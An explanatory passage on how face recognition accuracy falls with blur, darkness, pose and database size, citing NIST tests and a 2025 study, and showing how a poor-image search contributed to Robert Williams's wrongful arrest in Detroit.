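Face recognition has more official tests, because examiners can assemble millions of photographs of people whose identity they know. The software compares faces rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. A network turns each face into a list of numbers, and a program calculates how similar two lists are. To identify an unknown face, the software compares it with every entry in a database and returns the most similar ones, or only those whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

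Blur, darkness and distance lower the similarity between two pictures of the same person, just as they lower the margin of an ordinary classifier. If the similarity falls to a level typical of two strangers, the right person may no longer rank first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures how often this happens. *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems – and Why Does It Matter?* (2020), by William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares NIST's results for one leading program. Its error rate was 0.1% with good police portraits and 9.3% with pictures taken "in the wild", where people may look away from the camera or stand partly in shadow.

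A 2017 NIST test used video. At an airport boarding gate, where people walk towards a well-placed camera, the best program identified 94.4% of them. At a sports venue, the leading programs identified between 36% and 87%, depending on where the cameras were. Current programs are much more accurate, but the gap between camera positions illustrates how much the picture matters even when the software is the same. Neither comparison isolates blur or darkness, since head pose changed too.

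In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), Cuellar, To and Mehrotra generated artificial faces, varied the contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution separately, and searched for each face in a database. As the pictures got worse, the program more often failed to find the right person, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches, however, were most common near the original picture quality. This suggests that a program with a threshold tends to find nobody in a very poor picture instead of naming the wrong person.

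A face search without an effective threshold returns the most similar faces in its database, however weak the similarity, even if the right person isn't there. Larger databases also produce more false matches, even with a threshold. If the chance that a given stranger exceeds the threshold is one in a million, a search through 10 million faces will return ten strangers on average. The right person usually ranks above them if the picture is clear, but may not if it is blurred.

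A face recognition search using a poor image contributed to the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop, and its security camera recorded him in a baseball cap. The Michigan State Police compared a grainy still from the video with a database that included driving-licence photographs, and the results included an old photograph of Williams. The search report carried a warning that the result was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. Detectives then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked out Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the city settled his lawsuit in 2024.

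The contractor's choice did not independently confirm the search result, because it was based on the same poor video and the search had already selected a man who resembled the face in it. The two identifications therefore shared errors, as successive frames from a robot's camera do in steady fog. Checking where Williams was on the day of the theft would have provided evidence that did not depend on the camera.
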